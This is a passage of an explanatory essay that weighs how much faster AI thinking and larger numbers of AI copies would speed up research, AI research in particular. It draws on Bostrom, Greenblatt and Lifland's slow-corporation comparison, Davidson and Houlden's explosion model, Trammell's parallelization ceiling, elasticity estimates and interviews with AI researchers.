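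Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes, which makes them less useful for checking each other. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging the estimates of N copies reduces the error as much as averaging

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates would. With a correlation of 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent ones and a thousand are worth only 5. Research could suffer in a similar way, since a thousand groups of identical researchers might find the same 20 ideas 50 times over.

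Operators can make copies more independent by giving them different information. On the Bun project, the reviewers saw only the changed code, not the author's reasoning, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious bugs in code that had compiled without errors, including one that would have freed the same piece of memory twice. Even so, 19 known bugs got through. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, a difference that the author and both reviewers could easily miss.

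Mixing different models should help more. Mieczkowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which mixed teams were more accurate, but warn that models trained to be agreeable may not disagree with each other enough. Identical copies are probably good enough for a job like Bun, where tests catch most errors, but the thousandth copy adds almost nothing to a judgement that no test can check.

### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

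The formula has no term for the quality of each copy's thinking. Nick Bostrom treated quality separately in *Superintelligence*, where he described three ways in which a system could far exceed human intelligence:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Bostrom imagined a simulated human brain running 10,000 times as fast as a real one, which could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.
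- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. It does best on problems that it can split into parts and check separately.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, in roughly the way that people are smarter than other animals.

Bostrom thought any of the three could eventually build the other two, so they might all end up able to do the same things. Until then, they would be good at different problems. For example, he doubted that any number of mediocre writers working together could produce a novel as good as Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

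Current systems have some advantage in speed and number of copies, but they don't meet Bostrom's definition of a speed superintelligence because they can't do everything a person can. The Bun port resembles collective superintelligence on a very narrow task. Quality also affects how useful speed and extra copies are. Better agents need less checking and make fewer errors for others to fix, so a better model could raise both s and λ.

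### Would a fast dog be clever?

In a 1993 essay on the technological singularity, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He evidently thought it wouldn't. If today's models lack some ability that hard problems require, running them faster or in greater numbers may only produce more failures.

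Arithmetic supports part of this objection. Suppose an agent solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, and a test can identify correct solutions. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is then 63% with 100 independent attempts and 99% with 500. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, even 1,000 attempts give only a 0.1% chance of success. Speed and copies can therefore make an unreliable ability reliable, but they don't help if the agent has no chance of solving the problem.

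Language models can still achieve more than the comparison with a dog suggests. A dog can't write down what it learned yesterday and build on it, so what it learns over a thousand years doesn't accumulate. People have accumulated science over thousands of years without much change in their brains, because they could record results and correct each other. Models can also keep notes, write programs and test them. The compiler and the Bun port both took far more work than fits into one session, and copies of the model made progress by building on files that earlier copies had left.

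No one knows whether this can continue for the equivalent of a thousand years. It depends on whether a model can notice its own mistakes, because unnoticed mistakes accumulate along with the results. Bun's tests caught many of the copies' mistakes. On a problem without such tests, a fast model of limited ability could spend centuries of thinking time building on an early mistake.

### Thinking and experiments

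Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, made a different objection in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*. He used that word for the belief that enough intelligence could solve problems like ageing and disease by thought alone. Kelly argued that nobody could work out how cells age just by thinking harder about existing data. Someone has to do experiments on cells and patients, and a mind a million times as fast as a person's would spend most of its time waiting for the results.

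Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project spent thinking, which is Amdahl's law applied to science. If a project is 30% thinking and 70% experiments, instantaneous thought makes it only 1.4 times as fast. This limit matters a lot in fields such as spaceflight, where a launch can take years to prepare, and in medical trials that have to follow patients for years. It matters little in mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can often check an idea in seconds for very little money.

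Faster thinking can also change which experiments people need. Scientists often run an experiment before they have learned all they could from the last one, because their time is limited. A fast model could do the equivalent of months of human thinking about each result while the equipment is being set up for the next experiment. If that extra thought halved the number of experiments, the project in the example would become 2.9 times as fast. Many copies could also plan and analyse several experiments at once, if there were enough equipment to run them.

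How many experiments could be avoided this way is an empirical question, and the answer surely varies between fields. More thought helps a lot when existing data contain most of the answer and nobody has had time to look for it. It helps much less when the answer depends on something nobody has measured, so Kelly's objection should be strongest in young fields with little data and slow experiments.

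## What faster thinking would do to the pace of AI research

Faster thinking would help AI research more than most sciences, because AI experiments run on computers. But testing a new idea can still take weeks and many chips. Most estimates suggest that AI research would go between 2 and 30 times faster if fast AI systems did all of it. The estimates differ mainly in how far they assume better thinking can make up for a limited number of experiments. Few of them separate the effect of speed from the effect of having more or better researchers.

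### Slow corporations

One way to guess what much faster researchers would achieve is to imagine much slower ones. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland) compares three imaginary companies with the same total computing power. The table gives time as the staff experience it.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
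| Research staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | A normal mix | All world-class |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after it has replaced its staff with 200,000 copies of an AI system, each as good as the best human researchers and 50 times as fast. The copies do 50 years of work in one calendar year, so if the company has 10 million chips that year, each year of the copies' work gets only as much computing as 200,000 chips provide in a calendar year.

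SlowCorp would probably achieve very little, because its staff have only a week to use their enormous supply of chips. NormalCorp has 50 times SlowCorp's working time and 5 times its staff, and Greenblatt and Lifland guess that it would match SlowCorp's total progress in a tenth of a year or less. AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's working time and 50 times its staff, so they expect it to progress at least about 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, with a best guess of 20.

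These numbers are judgements, and a reader who thinks SlowCorp would do fairly well should expect less from AutomatedCorp too. The argument is aimed at people who think losing 98% of its working time would cripple a company but having 50 times as much would barely help. They need to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where more thinking stops being useful.

One possible reason is that 200,000 researchers would keep having the same ideas. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for this by cutting SlowCorp's staff only fivefold. They set the parallelization penalty λ to 0.7 for the step from 800 to 4,000 people and 0.3 for the step from 4,000 to 200,000, so each step is worth a factor of about three. They also assume that someone has made the copies varied enough to find the best ideas between them, which is a big assumption because copies of today's models tend to make the same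 mistakes.

A large staff also needs managing. One researcher interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) warned that AI workers might slow a project down by creating work for each other, such as code to review. Greenblatt and Lifland's factor of 50 already assumes that the copies coordinate better than people and hand some easy tasks to weaker, faster models. It also includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so each copy is at most about 17 times as fast as a person hour for hour. Current flagship models already write about 17 times as fast as people speak, but agents have a much smaller advantage on many whole tasks.

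Another objection, from economics, is that if AI companies already have a sensible balance of staff and chips, gaining labour might help them much less than losing it would hurt. Similarly, a farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water hardly helps. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computing power used in research has grown more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years, so progress doesn't depend on one narrow balance. They add that companies can't buy much faster employees at any price, so today's balance is poor evidence of what such employees would be worth. The first reply seems weaker, because the field also gained researchers over those years.

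In their most general reply, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people and have about as many chips. The aliens could have the same debate about whether thinking at human speed would help. We should expect that speedup and a further 50-fold speedup to be worth about the same, unless there is an independent reason to think that returns to thinking fall off just above the human level. Greenblatt and Lifland concede that the two speedups differ somewhat. A week, for example, is an awkwardly short time to start a project, so going from a week to a year probably helps more than going from a year to 50 years.

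The analogy is weakest for experiments that take a fixed time. To AutomatedCorp's staff, a month-long training run would feel like four years. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore any advantage AutomatedCorp would get from running computations for 50 years, and any trouble SlowCorp would have fitting its computations into a week. This simplifies the comparison but leaves out one of the main reasons to doubt that fast researchers would make fast progress.

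### Separating speed from copies

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give speed and the number of copies different weights. They imagine a company that replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while its computing power stays constant. They then estimate how fast the company's software would improve, where software means everything that makes AI better apart from more computing power. Their formula can be written as

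growth rate of software = constant × (speed × copies^λ)^α × C^(1 − α) × S^(−β)

where C is the computing power for experiments and S is the current level of software. The exponent α is the weight on thinking as opposed to experiments, and β reflects how quickly improvements become harder to find. Davidson and Houlden's central values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. At the start, this gives

- 30 times as many copies: 30^(0.6 × 0.5) = 2.8 times the pace
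- 30 times the speed: 30^0.5 = 5.5 times the pace
- both together: about 15 times the pace

Running copies faster helps more than adding copies because the penalty for working in parallel doesn't apply to speed. With these values, a company would need about 290 times as many copies to match the gain from running each one 30 times as fast. Either way, research speeds up by well under 30 times because the company has no more chips for experiments than before.

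If we ignore the quality of the staff, the same formula has NormalCorp progressing 11 times as fast as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp 23 times as fast as NormalCorp. Thinking speed alone contributes a factor of seven to each step. The results are close to Greenblatt and Lifland's guesses of 10 and 20, but this is weak confirmation because the exponents are guesses too. Davidson and Houlden know of no good evidence for λ. The company in their example would speed up by a factor of 5 instead of 15 if α were 0.3, and by a factor of 45 if it were 0.7.

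They therefore compare the formula with other estimates of the initial speed-up in software progress:

| Method | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Asking researchers for the total effect | 10× |
| Asking researchers about each source of gains separately | 28× |
| Asking researchers how much less computing power would slow them down | 21× |
| AI 2027's analysis, for AI that matches the best programmers | 5× |
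| AI 2027's analysis, for AI that matches the best researchers | 417× |
| The formula | 15× |
| Range that Davidson and Houlden use | 2–32×, median 8× |

Better research ability accounts for most of the difference between the two figures from AI 2027, 5 and 417, which suggests that skill matters far more than speed. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below most of the estimates partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements by the time a company can automate everything.

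After this initial jump, better software gives the company more AI labour, which improves the software further. Davidson and Houlden convert every gain into an equivalent increase in the number of copies. If λ is 0.6, an improvement that doubles thinking speed counts the same as one that allows about 3.2 times as many copies. Each doubling of software then multiplies the pace by 2^0.3 through extra labour and divides it by 2^0.25 because new ideas are harder to find, so each doubling takes about 3% less time than the last. They estimate that software had recently doubled every three months, so at eight times that pace it would double every 11 days.

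Progress can't accelerate like this forever, because there is a limit to how efficient software can become. With the model's central values, progress starts to slow after efficiency has improved by a few powers of ten. After running many simulations with different values, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years of progress in that time. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't have much confidence in the exact numbers.

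Even a large software explosion might not make each copy much faster. Davidson and Houlden cite Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold increase in effective computing power, about six years of progress at recent rates, might allow a thousand times as many copies, each thinking only four times as fast. The copies would also be much more capable. If so, speed would matter a lot when AI first takes over the research, but later gains would come mostly from having more copies and more capable ones.

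### A ceiling on parallel research

If λ is above zero, enough extra researchers can produce any pace of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. He imagines a team trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements.

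Trammell therefore proposes a ceiling:

effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input) and (what parallelization technology can handle)

Parallelization technology is whatever helps researchers divide up work, do it at the same time and put the results together. For the factory, an accurate simulator would let engineers test many changes at once. For AI research, Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. Better tools raise the ceiling, but developing them is also research, subject to the same limits.

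Whether automated research keeps accelerating then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the research input, it never matters, and the usual models are right.
- If it rises faster than technology in general but more slowly than the research input, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

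Trammell thinks that in the past, a shortage of researchers usually mattered more than a shortage of ways to use them, so historical data can't show where the ceiling is. AI could also raise the ceiling considerably as soon as it automates research, because copies may be much easier to coordinate than people. The question is how quickly the ceiling would rise after that.

The ceiling limits how many researchers can work usefully at once, so it strengthens the case for speed. Even if a thousand more engineers can't shorten a chain of five rounds of design and testing, engineers who think 50 times as fast can shorten the design part of every round, though the tests take as long as before. Trammell also lists ways around the ceiling that don't depend on adding researchers, such as copies with better judgement or more varied ways of thinking. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken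 longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Trammell says he hasn't shown that the ceiling will delay anything. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The paper behind his article also suggests studying past improvements to the same kind of training. If most of them work independently, researchers could have found them at the same time, whereas improvements that depend on earlier ones probably had to come in order.

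### Whether thinking can replace computing power

More careful thought can reduce the number of experiments needed by ruling out bad ideas in advance. How far this can go depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, σ. If σ is above 1, research can keep growing through added labour alone, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power sets a limit. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, calculate the research input, F, with the same formula that Demirer and colleagues use for programming, but with computing power and labour as the two inputs. When σ is 1, the formula multiplies powers of the two inputs, as Davidson and Houlden's does.

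Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies devoted a growing share of their spending to it, as one would expect if computing power can easily replace people. Their estimate of σ is 2.58.

But research may depend on the number of experiments near the size of the best current models, and those models kept growing. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share on experiments. If only these experiments count, the same data give a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

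The table shows how F would change if labour increased 900-fold (30 times as many copies, each running 30 times as fast) while computing power stayed constant. It gives labour and computing power equal weight and leaves out the parallelization penalty.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research input after a 900-fold rise in labour |
|---|---|
| 2.58, the estimate based on computing power | About 300× |
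| 1, as Davidson and Houlden assume | 30× |
| 0.5 | 2× |
| Near 0, the estimate based on frontier experiments | Almost unchanged |

The two estimates differ on almost everything that matters for a forecast. Whitfill and Wu also show that if σ is below 1 and computing power is fixed, software progress can explode only if each improvement makes later ones so much easier that a constant human staff could also cause an explosion. They find that condition fairly implausible.

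The data can't settle the question, partly because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had only one figure for how companies split computing power between research and training, OpenAI's in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year. They note that this could make the estimate based on frontier experiments badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of such experiments never changed. Readers of an early version suggested that better algorithms can reduce the computing power that experiments need as well as increase the number of AI researchers, so a feedback loop might continue even if neither experiments nor researchers can replace the other.

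A more basic problem for the question of speed is that Whitfill and Wu's estimates concern what happens when companies hire more people of the usual kind. They treat all labour as alike, and no company between 2014 and 2024 could hire people who thought 30 times as fast as their colleagues. A very fast researcher who studies every result in depth before choosing the next experiment might use less computing power than 30 ordinary researchers who each want to run their own experiments.

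Running AI researchers also takes up chips that could otherwise run experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that if an AI researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best people, a company should run no copies at all. That conclusion seems too strong. AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its chips to run its staff, about ten H100s per copy. By Davidson and Houlden's formula, losing a fifth of the computing power for experiments slows progress by only about 11%, and the extra labour adds far more than that. The argument works only if additional labour is worth almost nothing. But very fast copies need more computing power, and Greenblatt and Lifland leave out the savings from running copies more slowly.

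Skill at choosing experiments is a more plausible substitute for chips. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on this skill, which it calls experimental research taste, and expresses it as a multiplier on computing power. It estimates that the multiplier doubles with every 4.6-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model capability. One forecaster had assumed about 8 points when using the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI progress. With 4.6 points instead, the share of simulations in which better taste alone makes research accelerate rises from 51% to 88%. The result depends on assumptions about the parts of research taste that the tests don't cover. It also concerns more capable models, and running the same model faster improves its taste only if it uses the extra time to think more carefully.

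### Experiments that have to run in order

More chips allow more experiments at once, but each experiment still takes time. A training run adjusts a model's weights in a long series of steps, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. In each step, the chips run a batch of text forward through all the layers, then work backward through them to calculate the adjustments.

Larger batches reduce the number of training steps, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns from each step. If a run uses 20 trillion tokens and the largest useful batch is 20 million tokens, it needs a million steps. If delays inside and between chips make each step last at least a second, the run takes at least 11.6 days, even with unlimited chips. Larger models have more layers and usually train on more text, so their minimum times are longer. Epoch AI uses the term "latency wall"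 for the point at which a run can no longer grow without taking too long.

Faster links between chips would shorten training steps as well as speed up a stream of output. Speculative decoding wouldn't speed up training on existing text, because the chips already process all the tokens in a batch in parallel. But higher serial speed directly shortens reinforcement learning experiments, in which a model attempts tasks and developers adjust it according to how well it did, because the model has to write its attempts before each adjustment. If it writes 50,000 tokens per attempt at 60 tokens per second, the writing alone takes about 14 minutes per step. At 600 tokens per second, it takes 83 seconds.

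A company can also use better software to shorten training runs instead of improving the models. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which training has to become twice as fast whenever the pace of progress doubles. The chances of getting three or ten years of progress in one year changed by only one or two percentage points. But in their calculation, software improvements can always reduce training time. If an improvement halves the arithmetic in each step while the delays between chips stay the same, a run already near its minimum time gets hardly any shorter.

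### What researchers at AI companies expected

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that their company replaced each employee with 30 copies, each working 30 times as fast. In this version, computing power kept growing at its recent rate, and the copies didn't take any chips from experiments. The table converts the researchers' answers into speed-ups.

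| Researcher | One past project | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5× | 1.5–3× |
| 2 | 2–10× | 3.3× |
| 3 | 8–11×, possibly much more | 20× |
| 4 | 10× | 2.5–10× |
| 5 | No estimate | 3–10× |

Most of the researchers thought that the time experiments take to run would be the main constraint. One said that their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. They disagreed about how much AI staff could reduce this constraint. If AI staff ran experiments at the smallest useful scale, Researcher 1 expected the experimental part of a project to go 5% faster, and Researcher 3 expected it to go ten times as fast.

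Forethought's interviews also suggest that speed would help most with small experiments. These often take longer to program than to run, so faster programming would allow many more of them. Large experiments would benefit less, because researchers usually find the bugs at a smaller scale first. But some methods work only in large models, so small experiments would miss them. One researcher doubted that training on human feedback would have improved GPT-2, although it worked well for GPT-3 and GPT-4. Fast copies could also watch an experiment continuously and stop it as soon as the result was clear, which would free chips for the next one.

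The five researchers came from the interviewers' own professional networks and probably expected faster progress than most of the field. The scenario also changed both speed and the number of staff, so nobody had to estimate the effect of 30 times the speed alone. A person who answered "10 times" might have been thinking mostly of faster programming or mostly of a large team to check every experiment.

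### Evidence from 2026

The most direct evidence about speed is OpenAI's report that Ultrafast lets some of the company's researchers fit several rounds of experiments into a day. Ultrafast runs the same models faster, so the change can't come from a more capable model. The experiments were probably fairly short, since a faster agent can't shorten a test that takes all night to run. But the report includes no measurements, and more rounds of experiments may not produce proportionally more progress.

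Anthropic has reported that AI has not produced a sustained doubling of the overall pace of research. So fast writing isn't enough to double the pace while people still direct much of the work. This doesn't refute the forecasts of a 10- or 20-fold speedup, which assume that AI can do everything human researchers do. It also doesn't show what limited the gain, because an overall figure combines the effects of speed, numbers and skill.

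*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two feedback loops. Better algorithms change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps researchers find it. The second loop weakens if a company runs short of human labour for tasks AI can't do, or of computing power for experiments, training or running its AI researchers. Faster generation doesn't by itself relieve any of these shortages, and it can worsen the shortage of computing power, because generating each stream of text faster uses chips less efficiently.

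*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between getting more AI research work out of each chip and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. In its model, the tasks are complements, so doing some of them much faster has a limited effect while people are still needed for the rest. A more capable AI can take over some of those remaining tasks, but a faster version of the same AI can't. By design, the model excludes shortages of computing power for experiments, so it can't show whether they would slow progress after AI has taken over all the tasks.

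*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the wider economy, where the range of tasks that AI can do also determines the outcome. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough.

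None of these models was fitted to an experiment that changed only the speed of the researchers, but Trammell's proposed test could be adapted into one. Two groups of agents running the same model would work on a research problem, one at standard speed and the other at several times that speed. Both groups would have the same number of agents and the same chips for experiments. Comparing their progress after a week would give a direct estimate of how much the extra speed adds to progress. Repeating the test with more agents at standard speed would show how many extra copies it takes to match the faster group.
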